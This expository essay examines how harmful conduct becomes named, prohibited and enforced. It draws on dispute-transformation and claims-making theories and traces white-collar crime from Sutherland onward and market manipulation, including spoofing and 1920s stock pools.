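# How Previously Unnamed Kinds of Wrongdoing Came to Be Recognized and Policed

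## What it means for a wrong to go unrecognized

An unrecognized wrong is harmful conduct that lacks a shared name, a rule against it, or anyone to enforce the rule. White-collar crime, market manipulation, insider trading, sexual harassment and online harassment each went unrecognized for years, and some for decades. Sociologists and legal scholars have studied how such conduct comes to be recognized: who notices it, what evidence they have, and why legislatures and courts often act long after the harm began. People who study failures of artificial intelligence now have a practical interest in this history because they want to identify a kind of failure before it becomes common.

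Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years or so on the job. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, point out that asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when these men came to regard their breathlessness as a problem rather than as part of the work. British physicians were already writing about asbestosis in the 1920s, but the term was effectively unknown in the shipyard.

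"Unnamed" is therefore too loose a word. It runs together three conditions.

- There may be no concept. Each incident looks like bad luck, bad manners or a private failing, and nobody connects it with the others. A conceptual gap is the lack of a shared concept with which people could understand or report what happened to them; some philosophers argue that victims of sexual harassment faced one until the 1970s.
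- There may be a word in the trade but no rule. American stock traders had "pools" for pushing share prices around, and newspapers reported on them openly, before Congress legislated in 1934.
- There may be a rule that nobody enforces, where enforcement means investigation and sanction in actual cases. Job discrimination in the United States around 1980 came fairly close to this. The law forbade it and agencies existed to hear complaints, but few of the people who thought they had suffered it asked for a remedy.

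The remedies differ accordingly. Coining a word does little to get an unused rule enforced, while people who cannot yet say what happened to them gain little from the hiring of investigators. Whether a wrong has a name also depends on whose vocabulary one considers. Traders can have a precise term for a practice that their customers notice only as poor returns.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner and his co-authors trace the origins of legal disputes back to before anyone has complained. They start with an injury that the victim does not perceive. They imagine a population downwind of a nuclear test site, where some residents have cancer from the radiation and some of those do not know that they are ill. The shipyard workers felt the symptom but misjudged what it meant. Felstiner and his co-authors count both cases as unperceived injuries.

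A person first names an injury by deciding that an experience has been harmful. Blaming then attributes the injury to somebody's fault, which requires believing both that someone violated a norm and that something could be done about it. Complaints about the weather or inflation fail this test. Finally, claiming is telling the responsible party and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, offers less, or stalls in a way that looks like refusal, there is a dispute. An insulation worker, for example, names when he decides that his lungs are diseased, blames when he holds his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible, and claims when he asks one of them for money.

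Naming in this sense happens inside one person's head, so a thousand workers could each name their own illness without knowing that they share it. The history of a whole category of wrong requires a broader sense of naming, in which people come to see separate harmful experiences or acts as instances of one kind, usually with a word for it.

Felstiner and colleagues argue that most injuries never become disputes, and that most drop out early. Some people do not see the experience as an injury, some blame themselves, and others tell a friend but never the person responsible. The later steps are easier to count. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat 1981) used a January 1980 telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five federal court districts. Interviewers asked about 33 types of problem over the previous three years, leaving out most problems that involved less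 than $1,000. Just over 40 percent of households reported at least one grievance. The following figures chain the survey's percentages together to show what happens to 1,000 grievances of each type.

| Type of grievance | Claims | Disputes | Disputes with a lawyer | Court filings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 718 | 449 | 103 | 50 |
| Debt | 946 | 799 | 153 | 61 |
| After divorce | 879 | 765 | 588 | 451 |
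| Discrimination | 294 | 216 | 29 | 8 |

Discrimination grievances were unusual in how rarely they led to a claim. Fourteen percent of households reported one, compared with about 7 percent for debt, but fewer than a third of discrimination grievances led to a claim. In a further 26.6 percent, the person complained without asking for anything. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone turned away by an employer needs a job more than a remedy and so keeps looking, and that making the accusation may carry a stigma. Only eight in a thousand discrimination grievances led to a court filing, so a regulator who judged the amount of discrimination from filings would have missed nearly all of them.

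Apart from discrimination, though, these figures don't suggest that many grievances were dropped early. Roughly seven in ten led to a claim. *The antecedents of disputes* (Kritzer, 2011) reviews surveys from several countries and concludes that people who have a problem are quite likely to act on it. In Hazel Genn's English study, only about one in twenty people with a serious legal problem took no action. The type of problem was the best predictor of what people did, ahead of income and education. Some earlier American studies found much lower claiming rates (33 percent in one study of consumer problems), so the share of problems dropped early seems to depend on which problems researchers ask about and how serious a problem must be to count.

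These surveys cannot show whether most injuries go unperceived, because they begin with people who already think they have a problem. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, make this point about the 1980 survey. Miller and Sarat themselves discuss a related objection, that a fixed list of legal problems leaves out whatever the law might recognize later. Those omitted problems are all the cases of interest in a study of unrecognized wrongs. Researchers can sometimes avoid this limitation by identifying injured people without asking them. Kritzer describes studies of medical negligence that used hospital records to identify patients harmed by treatment, then checked which of them had made claims. The claim that most injuries go unperceived is plausible, but it rests on such studies and on argument, and hardly at all on the household surveys.

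Felstiner and his co-authors also warn against treating the stages as a fixed progression. They call the process subjective, unstable, reactive, complicated and incomplete. A conversation with a lawyer can persuade someone that an honest mistake was bad faith, with no outward sign that anything has changed. People revise their view of an injury in response to friends, opponents and officials, and the end of one dispute can start another. The order of the stages can also change. Kritzer cites research by Sally Lloyd-Bostock in which people decided to seek compensation before they assigned blame.

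A case from Chicago illustrates the instability. A woman whom police had strip-searched during a routine traffic citation described on television how she had won damages from the police department. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. They became willing to speak of a grievance after someone else's claim had succeeded, a change that Felstiner and his co-authors describe as one from shame to outrage. They also give an example of the opposite effect. Legislatures enacted workers' compensation early in the twentieth century as the answer to industrial accidents, and it may have helped persuade workers to trust their employers with safety and give up claims to control the workplace.

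Courts treat disputes one at a time and usually award money to one person. In the Chicago case, the woman's lawsuit had turned a shared grievance into an individual one, and the broadcast made it collective again. Many people can therefore win claims over the same conduct without anyone recognizing it as a distinct kind of wrong, if each claim ends in a private payment and nobody compares them.

Fitzgerald and Dickins complain that the scheme describes the steps without explaining what moves anyone from one to the next, and that the idea of stages may be partly tautological. They propose three influences on naming. The first is a "trigger event", something vivid, serious or disruptive enough to force a reappraisal. The second is the reaction of third parties, who can tell a victim that an incident is worth a fight or that it is nothing. The third is change in the surrounding norms, which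 they illustrate with how differently women responded to the same treatment by men in 1930 and in 1980.

### Problems as the work of claims-makers

A separate tradition in sociology starts from the public argument instead of the victim. Howard Becker wrote in 1963 that "social groups create deviance by making rules whose infraction constitutes deviance". Schneider, in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, thinks this line should have guided research on social problems as well. Herbert Blumer argued in 1971 that a social problem exists mainly in how a society defines it, and described the typical stages from first attention to official plan. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse took this idea furthest in their 1977 book *Constructing Social Problems*, which defines a social problem as people making claims about some condition and other people responding. These claims take ordinary,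 observable forms such as lawsuits, letters of protest, press conferences and boycotts. A claims-maker is a person or group that argues publicly that some condition is a problem and that somebody should act on it.

Spector and Kitsuse call the condition itself "putative". Schneider (2018) explains in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On* that they use the condition as evidence only as it appears in what people say about it, though they do not deny that there is a real world. They study whether a claim is viable, meaning whether people sustain it over time and across different groups, and set aside whether it is true. They also sketch four stages. Claims-makers persuade others that their concern is justified, and then that their proposed response is reasonable. Once institutions adopt an official definition of the problem, new claims-makers attack the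 official response. Finally, some of them abandon the established procedures and build alternatives.

The idea in this theory most relevant to unrecognized wrongs is that the amount of harm does not settle which claims succeed. Schneider notes that many bad conditions have long histories but no record of anyone making public claims about them, in part because the people who suffered could not speak publicly or had nobody who would listen. Claims can also rise and fall while the supposed harm stays roughly the same. The sociologist Gale Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, recalls the film *Reefer Madness*, which linked marijuana to insanity, violence and suicide and fitted well with a 1930s campaign to criminalize the drug, but which college students in the 1970s watched as a comedy.

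In 1985, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch questioned how anyone could know that the harm itself had stayed the same. Sociologists who say that only the definitions changed are making a factual claim about the condition, which their own theory rules out. Schneider concedes that Spector and Kitsuse made this mistake themselves when discussing marijuana.

The objection is hard to answer within the strict theory, and a historian of wrongdoing has little reason to try, because calling a wrong unrecognized already implies that harmful conduct existed before anyone campaigned against it. A weaker thesis survives, that harm and success in claims-making are separate and should be measured independently. This thesis is compatible with the work on disputes, and it allows for campaigns that succeed even when the conduct they target does little or no harm.

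Gale Miller observes that even studies of how claims begin typically choose campaigns that later became part of official policy. The histories of sexual harassment and insider trading are available because the campaigns against them succeeded. Harms that were never named are missing from the record, as are most failed campaigns, so one cannot tell from the successes how often a well-founded claim succeeds. The sociologist Joel Best worries that the field's habit of studying one case at a time discourages generalization, even though most researchers assume that many problems develop in similar ways.

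### When each view expects recognition

The work on disputes implies that recognition depends on what victims can see. It should come early when an injury is sudden and easy to attribute to someone and victims meet one another, and late when the harm is slow or thinly spread or victims blame themselves. A customer who loses a little on every trade to a manipulator may never get as far as naming the injury. Private complaints should also exist well before the wrong has a public name, and many more reports should quickly follow once one person's claim succeeds.

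On the claims-making view, when a wrong is recognized depends on whether a group exists that wants to take up the issue, has access to reporters and legislators, and can offer a remedy that officials find reasonable. Recognition could then come while the harm is steady or even falling, and one of two equally harmful practices could go unrecognized much longer than the other.

The Chicago episode fits both views. The women already had experiences they could describe, as the first view expects, and they described them only after a court victory and a television broadcast. Telling the views apart in a particular case requires knowing what changed just before the name appeared. If victims had recently learned something, or a new kind of injury had made the conduct easier to see, the case favors the account based on perception. It favors the account based on claims if the same evidence had been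 available for years and what was new was an organization or an ambitious official.

### Four dates and six signals

Answering such questions requires dates, and four of them make cases comparable.

The first known trace is the earliest surviving evidence of the conduct, whether or not anyone understood it at the time. The name dates from when people began to treat separate acts as examples of one kind of harmful conduct. A neutral trade term for the practice counts only as a trace. The rule dates from the first binding prohibition that covers the conduct in a stated jurisdiction, whether a legislature enacted it or a court read it into older law. First enforcement is the first case in which an authority investigated and sanctioned someone under that rule.

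The recognition lag is the time from the first known trace to any one of the other three dates, so a figure for it means little unless we know which date it uses. The dates may fall out of order, as when a court punishes conduct under a general fraud law before anyone has a special word for it. Measured lags are also inherently prone to error, because someone may later find an older trace, which would lengthen the lag, or a forgotten early prosecution, which would shorten the lag to enforcement.

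A trace becomes an institutional signal only when it reaches a body that can compare cases or act on them, such as a court, regulator, hospital, newspaper or research group. Six kinds of signal recur. One is a cluster of complaints, which forms only after victims have noticed an injury and spoken about it. Wrongs whose victims notice nothing have to come to light through one of the other five.

- Patterns in records: someone counts or compares files that an organization kept for another purpose, as the researchers did who looked for injured patients in hospital records.
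- Clusters of complaints: many people report similar treatment to the same office or newsroom within a short time, like the women who phoned the Chicago station.
- Disclosure by insiders: an employee or former participant describes the practice to somebody outside it, often with documents.
- Official inquiries: a legislature, court or regulator compels witnesses and papers, and investigators get to see many instances side by side.
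- A conspicuous disaster or victim: one event is so visible, or one victim so hard to dismiss, that reporters and officials go looking for similar cases.
- Comparison of cases by an outsider: a scholar, doctor or journalist collects incidents that the participants thought unrelated and argues that they belong together.

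## White-collar crime

White-collar crime is, roughly, lawbreaking by respectable people in the course of business, such as price-fixing, false advertising, bribery, embezzlement, and manipulation of the stock exchange. American law already forbade most of this when a sociologist gave it that name in 1939. Courts and commissions had been ruling against large companies for decades, and their decisions were public. Yet hardly anyone counted those decisions as part of the crime problem, and criminologists had not considered them when developing theories of why people commit crimes.

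### A name that failed and a name that lasted

Edward Alsworth Ross had proposed an earlier term, "criminaloid", in *Sin and Society* (1907) for a person who prospers by practices that public opinion does not yet effectively condemn. Many criminaloids were guilty under the law, but neither they nor their neighbors thought of them as criminals. Ross's examples include a banker who lends his depositors' money to himself under corporate aliases and a publisher who pays bribes to get his textbooks into schools. Ross's criminaloid works through middlemen and prefers victims he will never meet, and he may be a faithful husband and a generous neighbor. Ross also tells of a St. Louis politician who took $25,000 to vote against a franchise, then returned it as unearned after accepting a larger sum to vote for the franchise.

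In the book's opening chapter, Ross traces the new offenses to people's growing dependence on strangers. A city dweller gets water from a main instead of a well, keeps money in a banker's safe instead of an old stocking, and trusts inspectors to judge his food and drugs. Each new dependence creates a chance for betrayal. The public has strong feelings about the old sins but needs time to develop them about new ones, and Ross thought the length of this recognition lag depended mostly on how quickly editors, writers, teachers and clergymen raised the alarm.

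Berger (2011) notes in *White-Collar Crime* that Edwin Sutherland, the Indiana University criminologist whose term replaced Ross's "criminaloid," wrote of the "white-collar criminaloid" in the 1934 edition of his textbook. Dropping the suffix helped, because calling a man criminal-like concedes that he is not a criminal. Under Ross's definition, people also stopped being criminaloids once the public condemned what they did.

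The wording alone can't explain why Sutherland's term caught on. In 1935 another criminologist, Albert Morris, wrote about criminals of the "upperworld", a phrase that called them criminals outright but never became the standard name. Sutherland also had a use for his term within his own profession. While Ross wanted editors and preachers to be indignant, Sutherland told criminologists that their data were wrong, which gave them something to investigate. By the time of Donald Newman's *White-Collar Crime* (1958), they had studied the wartime black market, the Detroit wholesale meat trade and embezzlers, and every recent criminology textbook discussed the subject.

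### The biased sample

Sutherland introduced the term in Philadelphia on December 27, 1939, in his presidential address to the American Sociological Society, at a joint session with the economists. In the printed version, *White-Collar Criminality* (Sutherland, 1940), he remarked that economists knew business methods but did not think of them as crime, and that many sociologists knew crime but did not look for it in business. He insisted that he wanted to reform nothing "except criminology".

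His argument starts with the case histories and statistics that criminologists took from the police, the criminal and juvenile courts, and the prisons. In those records, crime was heavily concentrated among the poor, and fewer than 2 percent of the people sent to prison in a year belonged to the upper class. Criminologists inferred that crime came from poverty, or from conditions they associated with it, such as slum neighborhoods, "feeblemindedness" and "deteriorated" families.

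But the police and the criminal courts seldom dealt with the offenses of business and professional people. Inspectors, administrative boards and commissions handled some of them, civil courts handled others as claims for damages, and many led to no official action. The theories therefore rested on a sample that left out most offenders of one class. Sutherland concluded that they plainly failed for well-off offenders, most of whom had not grown up in slums or been problem children. He thought they failed for poor offenders too, because they identified no process common to both groups. He proposed such a process, differential association, in which people learn crime from others who already practice it and have little close contact with people who keep the law. In his account, a graduate who joins a firm where crooked dealing is customary learns it much as a boy in a rough neighborhood learns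 to steal.

Edwin Sutherland relied on scattered examples for evidence. In 1908 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, reported violations of law in 75 percent of the banks examined over three months. An officer of a grocery chain embezzled $600,000 in one year, six times the annual losses from five hundred burglaries and robberies of the chain's stores. A surety company, which insures employers against dishonest staff, knew of a series of embezzlements in which 90 percent of the offenders escaped prosecution because a trial would have made it harder to recover the money.

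Sutherland described these examples as illustrations, not proof, and admitted that no accurate statistical comparison of the two classes existed. The examples do show that police and court files left out a great deal of crime. To support his stronger claim, that crime is not closely correlated with poverty, he needed rates of offending for both classes, which he did not have. A theory of why people commit burglary could also still be correct even if bankers commit fraud.

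### Counting offenses without convictions

To answer the obvious objection that people whom no court had convicted were not criminals, Sutherland proposed four criteria to supplement conviction. He defended each by pointing out that criminologists already used it when they studied the poor.

1. Decisions by other agencies count. Criminologists drew freely on juvenile courts, many of which had no criminal jurisdiction. An order of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, should count as well. One such order told several car makers to stop advertising 6 percent interest on installment purchases when the true rate was 11 percent.
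2. Behavior counts if a court would probably have convicted. Criminologists accepted the verified life history of an offender who had never been to court. Stockholders' suits and the files of surety companies contained equally good evidence.
3. Behavior counts if the offender escaped conviction merely through pressure on the court or agency. Nobody left racketeers out of criminology because they had frightened the witnesses. Business offenders had the class bias of the courts on their side, and influence over how officials applied the law.
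4. Accessories count. In a kidnapping case the FBI might pursue twenty-five people who hid the victim or passed the ransom money. Yet after a court found Judge Manton guilty of accepting $664,000 in bribes, nobody prosecuted the six or eight companies that had paid him.

The second of these is the most open to abuse, because a researcher has to guess what a court would have done. Sutherland's main study avoided the problem by counting only decisions that courts or commissions had made. He had been collecting data since 1928, eleven years before the address.

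In *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?*, Sutherland (1945) looked for decisions against the 70 largest industrial and mercantile corporations in the United States under four kinds of law: antitrust, false advertising, labor relations, and infringement of patents, copyrights and trademarks. He found 547, an average of 7.8 per corporation, and every corporation had at least one. Criminal courts had made only 49 of them, or 9 percent. In the rest of the paper, he argues over how many of the other 498 were also findings of crime.

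Sutherland took two criteria for crime from legal scholars. The law must describe the act as socially injurious, and it must provide a penalty. All 547 decisions met the first. To test the second, he traced how each statute was enforced, through to the last step. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 explicitly makes violations a misdemeanor, but the government may also ask a judge for an injunction, and injured parties may sue for three times their losses. The Trade Commission usually began by getting a company's promise to stop or ordering it to desist. If the company ignored the order, the commission could go to court, and defying the court was contempt, punishable by fine or imprisonment. Sutherland compared the early steps to probation, since a thief on probation has still committed larceny. He argued that the second criterion requires only that an act be punishable, not that anyone actually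 punish it.

He excluded 74 infringement decisions under this test because nothing in them amounted to a penalty, and counted the remaining 473 as decisions that a crime had occurred. That is nearly ten times the number from criminal courts, and almost all of the increase depends on accepting that a penalty at the end of a civil procedure makes the original act a crime.

The totals grew in his book, *White Collar Crime* (1949), which added railroad rebates, financial fraud, violations of war regulations and some other offenses. It reports 980 decisions against the 70 corporations, an average of 14 each. According to Newman's summary, 158 came from criminal courts, 298 from civil courts and 129 from courts of equity, which issue injunctions; the rest were administrative. The added offenses explain only part of the growth, because Berger's percentages imply that about 780 of the 980 decisions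 involved the original four kinds.

Sutherland classed 97.1 percent of the corporations as "recidivists" because they had two or more decisions against them. The comparison with a repeat offender is loose, since the companies averaged 14 decisions over about 45 years, or roughly one every three years for an organization with an enormous number of transactions. The study shows that adverse decisions were normal among the largest American firms, but it can't show whether those firms broke the law more often than small firms or anyone else.

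### Why nobody had added up the decisions

The decisions were public. According to the book's preface, a list of citations for them would be about a quarter as long as the book, and readers could compile their own statistics from the same sources. But the decisions were spread across separate courts and agencies, and most of the agencies had no reason to use the word "crime".

Sutherland thought that legislators had probably kept businesses out of criminal court on purpose. He called the injunction in the Sherman Act a clever invention because it let the government enforce a criminal law without putting the defendant in a criminal court. The bills that created the Trade Commission and extended the antitrust law originally contained ordinary criminal procedures, but congressional committees replaced them with milder ones. In 1940, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division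 argued for civil fines on the ground that they carry no stigma. The department had already spared businesses that stigma more often than it spared trade unions. Of its successful antitrust actions between 1890 and 1929, 27 percent of those against businesses were criminal prosecutions, compared with 71 percent of those against trade unions.

Firms also avoided words that implied wrongdoing. A food manufacturer under orders to stop misrepresenting its products hired a chemist to check its advertising. When the chemist called some proposed claims "dishonest" or "fraudulent", his manager told him to write instead that "it would not be good policy" to make them. This wording would have made fraud harder to find in a later search of the firm's correspondence.

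Victims could not correct the record. Sutherland observed that a consumer may not learn for years that producers have agreed on a price, and that no single purchase costs enough to be worth a fight. He cites the nineteenth-century speculator Daniel Drew, who took a large sum from Cornelius Vanderbilt and, after Vanderbilt retaliated, resolved to take money only from outsiders scattered across the country. Embezzlement was the exception because its victim is usually an employer, who can count the missing money and is more powerful than the thief. Laws against it came long before laws to protect investors and consumers.

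The perception-based account explains fairly well why these offenses went unnoticed, but less well why they were named in 1939. Consumers had not suddenly learned anything, and the evidence had been available for years. What had changed was that Sutherland was now publicizing the problem in order to overturn an existing theory of crime. Conditions also favored him, because businessmen had lost prestige in the Depression and Congress was passing new laws to regulate them. Of the decisions in the 1945 study, 63 percent date from 1935 to 1943, so some of what Sutherland counted was a recent burst of enforcement by officials who had changed their minds about business before criminologists did.

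### Tappan's objection

Paul Tappan, a lawyer and sociologist, attacked the whole approach in 1947. He argued that only people convicted under the criminal law were criminals, and that criminologists should not add others. He defined a crime as an intentional violation of criminal law, committed without defense or justification, that the state treats as a felony or misdemeanor. His concern was partly political. In a passage that Newman quotes, Tappan warns that vague definitions let a judge, an administrator or even a sociologist apply the word "criminal" to anyone he considers "nefarious". He thought the technicalities of criminal law protected people from this.

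Sutherland had published most of his answer two years earlier, and the 1949 book repeats that answer's central sentence about acts being punishable. Berger adds that Sutherland was also motivated by concern about corporate influence, which corporations had used to stay out of the criminal courts and which he did not want to decide what criminologists studied.

Tappan's rule cannot be used to answer Sutherland's question, because a researcher who suspects that officials' choice of procedure is biased cannot let that choice define the sample. Tappan has a better case when the claim is about a particular company rather than the total. Many regulatory laws require no proof of intent, and Newman points out that a manufacturer could break the food laws through an honest mistake. Sutherland replied that ordinary criminal law in many states also dispenses with proof of intent or the presumption of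 innocence for some offenses, including bigamy and passing bad checks. He added that the Trade Commission selected flagrant cases, about 1,500 a year from some 50,000 advertisements that it thought probably false. A dealer who advertises gumwood furniture as mahogany rarely does so by mistake. Intent is therefore likely across the advertising cases as a group, but this doesn't prove that any particular defendant meant to deceive.

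Others objected on sociological grounds. Responding in 1950 to the study of Detroit meat dealers, the sociologist Ernest Burgess said that such people should not appear in studies of criminals because they did not see themselves as criminals, no churches, schools or newspapers organized any condemnation of them, and the laws had turned lawful acts into crimes overnight. He added that if everyone who broke administrative rules was a criminal, criminals would greatly outnumber everybody else. His point about sudden laws is a fair one about blame. But his first two reasons would exclude every unrecognized wrong, since a wrong is unrecognized when offenders feel no shame and the public does not condemn it. Sutherland's book answers the first reason by saying that how offenders come to think of themselves as criminals is only one problem in criminology, and that some people mistake it for the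 whole subject. Businessmen did privately think of themselves as "law violators", and some were proud of it.

The dispute has since lost much of its interest. Shapiro (1980), in *Thinking About White Collar Crime*, calls it trivial and arbitrary, and suggests speaking of white-collar "illegalities" so that researchers can ask which of them the state treats as crimes, and why. She takes the point from Vilhelm Aubert, who argued in 1952 that these acts were worth studying precisely because their status was uncertain. That seems right, though it was easier to argue after Sutherland had drawn attention to these acts.

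### The missing names

Just before publication, lawyers for Sutherland's publisher, the Dryden Press, insisted that he delete the names of all 70 corporations, according to *Two generations of Sutherland's white-collar war crime data and beyond* (Galliher and Guess, 2008). The publisher feared lawsuits over the word "crime", since most of the firms had not technically been convicted of any. Indiana University also wanted the names removed because it feared offending wealthy business donors.

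The lawyers' reason fits the decisions better than it fits the corporations. Criminal courts had made only 16 percent of the decisions, but according to Berger, about 60 percent of the corporations had at least one criminal conviction.

Sutherland wrote in his preface that he left out the companies' names because scientific writers often conceal the identity of living offenders and because naming companies would distract from the theory. He did not mention lawyers or donors. He acknowledged that he could not cite the decisions without revealing whom they concerned, so readers could count his entries but could not check them against the originals. The names were restored only in the uncut edition, Sutherland (1983), more than thirty years after his death. It showed that the meatpackers Armour and Swift had 50 violations each and General Motors had 40.

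### Offender or offense?

Sutherland defined white-collar crime as crime by a respectable person of high social status in the course of his occupation. In 1970, Herbert Edelhertz, a former head of the Justice Department's fraud section, defined it instead as any illegal act that uses concealment or guile, and no physical means, to gain money, property or some advantage. Under his definition, a bank teller could commit white-collar crime as well as the head of the bank, so the two definitions classify some simple cases differently.

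| Case | Sutherland's definition | Edelhertz's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank's president embezzles | Yes | Yes |
| A teller embezzles | Doubtful: at work, but low status | Yes |
| A wealthy banker burgles a house | No: outside his work | No: physical means |
| A wealthy banker lies on a private tax return | No: outside his work | Yes |
| A waitress conceals her tips from the tax authorities | No: low status | Yes |

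On either view, wealth alone does not make an offender's crime white-collar, so a rich person's burglary does not count. A bank teller's theft is harder to classify, and Sutherland did not follow his own definition. His address cites lie-detector tests in several Chicago banks, which indicated that 20 percent of all employees had stolen bank property. His book calls embezzlement by a subordinate "one of the most foolish of white collar crimes" because the victim is so much stronger than the thief.

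Shapiro gives the best argument against defining the category by status. If it contains only rich offenders, researchers have no poor offenders to compare them with, and so cannot tell whether the rich get lighter treatment for similar conduct. She notes that researchers who found that class affected the treatment of mental illness did not begin by defining a separate "Park Avenue mental illness".

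Defining white-collar crime by offense also has drawbacks. Investigators and prosecutors adopted Edelhertz's version, and Berger, following other criminologists, complains that the powerful people Sutherland had wanted to expose were then overlooked. The definition also covers minor offenses by ordinary people. Baker (2004), in *The Sociological Origins of "White-Collar Crime"*, asks whether millions of middle-class Americans are white-collar criminals, given that it is a federal crime to import prescription drugs without authorization or to share copyrighted music. The stress on nonphysical means also draws attention away from unsafe workplaces and polluted rivers, where decisions made on paper cause bodily injury.

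The disagreement over the definition caused practical problems for those who had to use the term. *Definitional Dilemma* (Helmkamp, Ball and Townsend, 1996) records a three-day workshop in West Virginia at which about fifteen experts tried to agree on a definition. Dick Johnston, director of the National White Collar Crime Center, told them that state agencies were asking legislatures for money to fight economic crime. Legislators were sympathetic but wanted to know how the problem compared with the previous year or with neighboring states, and the agencies had little reliable data to give them. The workshop settled on a working definition, but the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences* (2001) reported that scholars had still not reached a consensus.

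### From rules to prosecutions

Enforcement of the Sherman Act started slowly. Congress gave the Justice Department no extra money for it, and the department had no separate antitrust division for thirteen years. Berger reports that in that time the department won one of the six criminal cases it brought and three of the sixteen civil cases. The first eleven people to go to prison for antitrust violations were labor and union defendants. No corporate official was jailed for such violations until 1961, when executives who had fixed the prices of electrical equipment served 25 days.

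A broader drive against white-collar crime came in the 1970s. In *Social Movement Against White-Collar Crime*, Katz (1980) attributed it mainly to independent law enforcement officials, especially prosecutors, who acted as "moral entrepreneurs", people who campaign to create or enforce rules. Prosecutors could both make public claims about wrongdoing and indict people for it. Many of the scandals concerned government itself. In these years, Watergate forced President Nixon to resign and sent White House officials to court. Katz judged that the drive led to convictions of prominent people but no major institutional reform. He also expected it to last, partly because enforcement was spread among many offices that no central authority could easily control.

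The drive changed less for large companies than the headlines suggested. Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager repeated Sutherland's study using federal actions against the 477 largest American manufacturers in 1975 and 1976. According to Berger's summary, about 60 percent of the companies faced at least one action in those two years, and 8 percent of the companies accounted for more than half of all violations. Fewer than 3 percent of the sanctions were criminal. Prosecutors had become willing to charge prominent individuals, but agencies still handled most corporate violations outside the criminal courts, as they had in Sutherland's day.

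As of 2011, the FBI's annual crime statistics, which date from the 1930s, still had almost nothing on corporations. They covered embezzlement, fraud and forgery, but the people police arrest for these offenses are mostly of modest means. Anyone who wanted a national figure for corporate offenses still had to search each agency's files, and few researchers had tried since Sutherland. Such studies have a version of the bias he complained of, because they can count only the violations that some agency chose to pursue.

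### Four dates and a first signal

White-collar crime covers so many offenses that its dates depend on which one we choose. Sutherland included cheating with weights and measures, which the Hebrew prophets denounced. Restraint of trade, the largest group in his count, is a better choice. Sutherland says that the common law had been moving against it for at least two centuries before 1890, so the first known trace is no later than the seventeenth century. The first federal rule was the Sherman Act of 1890, and the first successful prosecution under it came by 1903. Ross grouped such conduct with other wrongdoing by respectable people in 1907, and Sutherland introduced the lasting term, "white-collar crime," in 1939, 49 years after the Sherman Act.

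The first institutional sign of white-collar crime came from official inquiries. The federal Commissioner of Corporations, the Trade Commission and several congressional committees each found violations common to nearly every firm in an industry, but each reported only on the industry it was investigating. The records already contained a pattern across industries and statutes, which became visible when Sutherland started counting violations in 1928.

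## Market manipulation

Sutherland's examples of white-collar crime included manipulating the stock exchange, which federal law did not address until 1934. Market manipulation is, roughly, trading or spreading information to push a price away from the level ordinary buying and selling would set. The economist Craig Pirrong defines it as "intentional conduct that causes market prices to diverge from their competitive level". He does not think manipulation can be proved just by showing that someone's trading moved a price. That must be right, since almost any large order moves a price a little.

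The word covers several quite different methods.

- False rumors: a trader spreads an untrue statement about a company, trades while others believe it, and reverses the trade once the truth comes out.
- Wash sales: a trader sells shares to himself, so that the published record shows activity although the shares have the same owner as before. When two traders arrange this between them, lawyers speak of matched orders.
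- Corners: a trader buys so much of the available supply of a stock or commodity that people who have promised to deliver it must buy from him at his price.
- Pools: a group of traders lets one manager trade a single stock for them. On the usual account, the manager makes the stock look busy, waits for the public to buy, and sells to them.
- Spoofing: a trader places orders that he intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand.

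False rumors and wash sales are deceptive in themselves. Lawmakers have had more trouble with pools and spoofing, because an honest trader might have placed any one of the orders used in these schemes.

### How a spoofer moves a price

An exchange's order book lists the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell, and how much they want to trade at each price. Suppose a spoofer wants to buy 100 shares cheaply.

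| Step | Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the spoof | 300 at $10.00 | 300 at $10.02 |
| The spoofer adds a small order to buy and a large one to sell | 300 at $10.00; his 100 at $9.99 | 300 at $10.02; his 5,000 at $10.02 |
| The other buyers withdraw, and a worried owner sells to him at $9.99 | None | 300 at $10.02; his 5,000 at $10.02 |
| He cancels the large order, and the buyers return | 300 at $10.00 | 300 at $10.02 |

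The spoofer's 5,000 shares are behind 300 others in the queue at $10.02, so he is unlikely to sell any of them in the fraction of a second before he cancels. He then runs the scheme in reverse. He offers his 100 shares at $10.03 and places an order to buy 5,000 at $10.00. The sellers at $10.02 withdraw, hoping for more, and a hurried buyer pays him $10.03. He has made four cents a share, or $4, and can repeat the scheme.

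The other traders are reacting sensibly. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, explain that in an anonymous market anyone who trades might know something that the price does not yet reflect. Traders who make a living by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers protect themselves by adjusting their quotes when orders pile up on one side, and a spoofer exploits this habit. If spoofing and similar schemes become common, these traders widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to protect themselves, which makes trading more expensive for everyone.

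### Pools and their defenders

A pool in the 1920s usually began with an agreement, often in writing, that gave a manager authority over one stock for a fixed period and divided the gains or losses among the members. *The Institution of Experience*, the SEC Historical Society's history of self-regulation on American exchanges, describes how the members then bought quietly and sold the stock back and forth among themselves to raise the price. People who followed the ticker tape, which reported each trade, saw the activity and bought too. When the price had risen far enough, the members sold out and left the newcomers with the losses.

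New York Stock Exchange officials had long known about market manipulation, and in 1912 a House investigation into the "Money Trust" found that they had done nothing about it. Reformers wanted to control the Exchange by making it incorporate. Legislators held back because they did not want the Exchange to lose the power it had, as a private club, to punish members for conduct that was unethical but not illegal. Ten years after the investigation, the Exchange's president told a newspaper that impartial investigators always came away amazed at the Exchange's machinery.

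By 1929 pools were routine. The president of the Exchange said there was little he could do about them, and the SEC Historical Society agrees. Floor traders, who bought and sold for their own accounts, and specialists, who each handled trading in particular stocks, dominated the governing committee. Both groups regarded pools as a normal benefit of the job. The Exchange did forbid wash sales, so its members accepted that some ways of faking activity were wrong. After the crash, President Hoover asked the Exchange to outlaw pools, but it refused, according to the SEC Historical Society.

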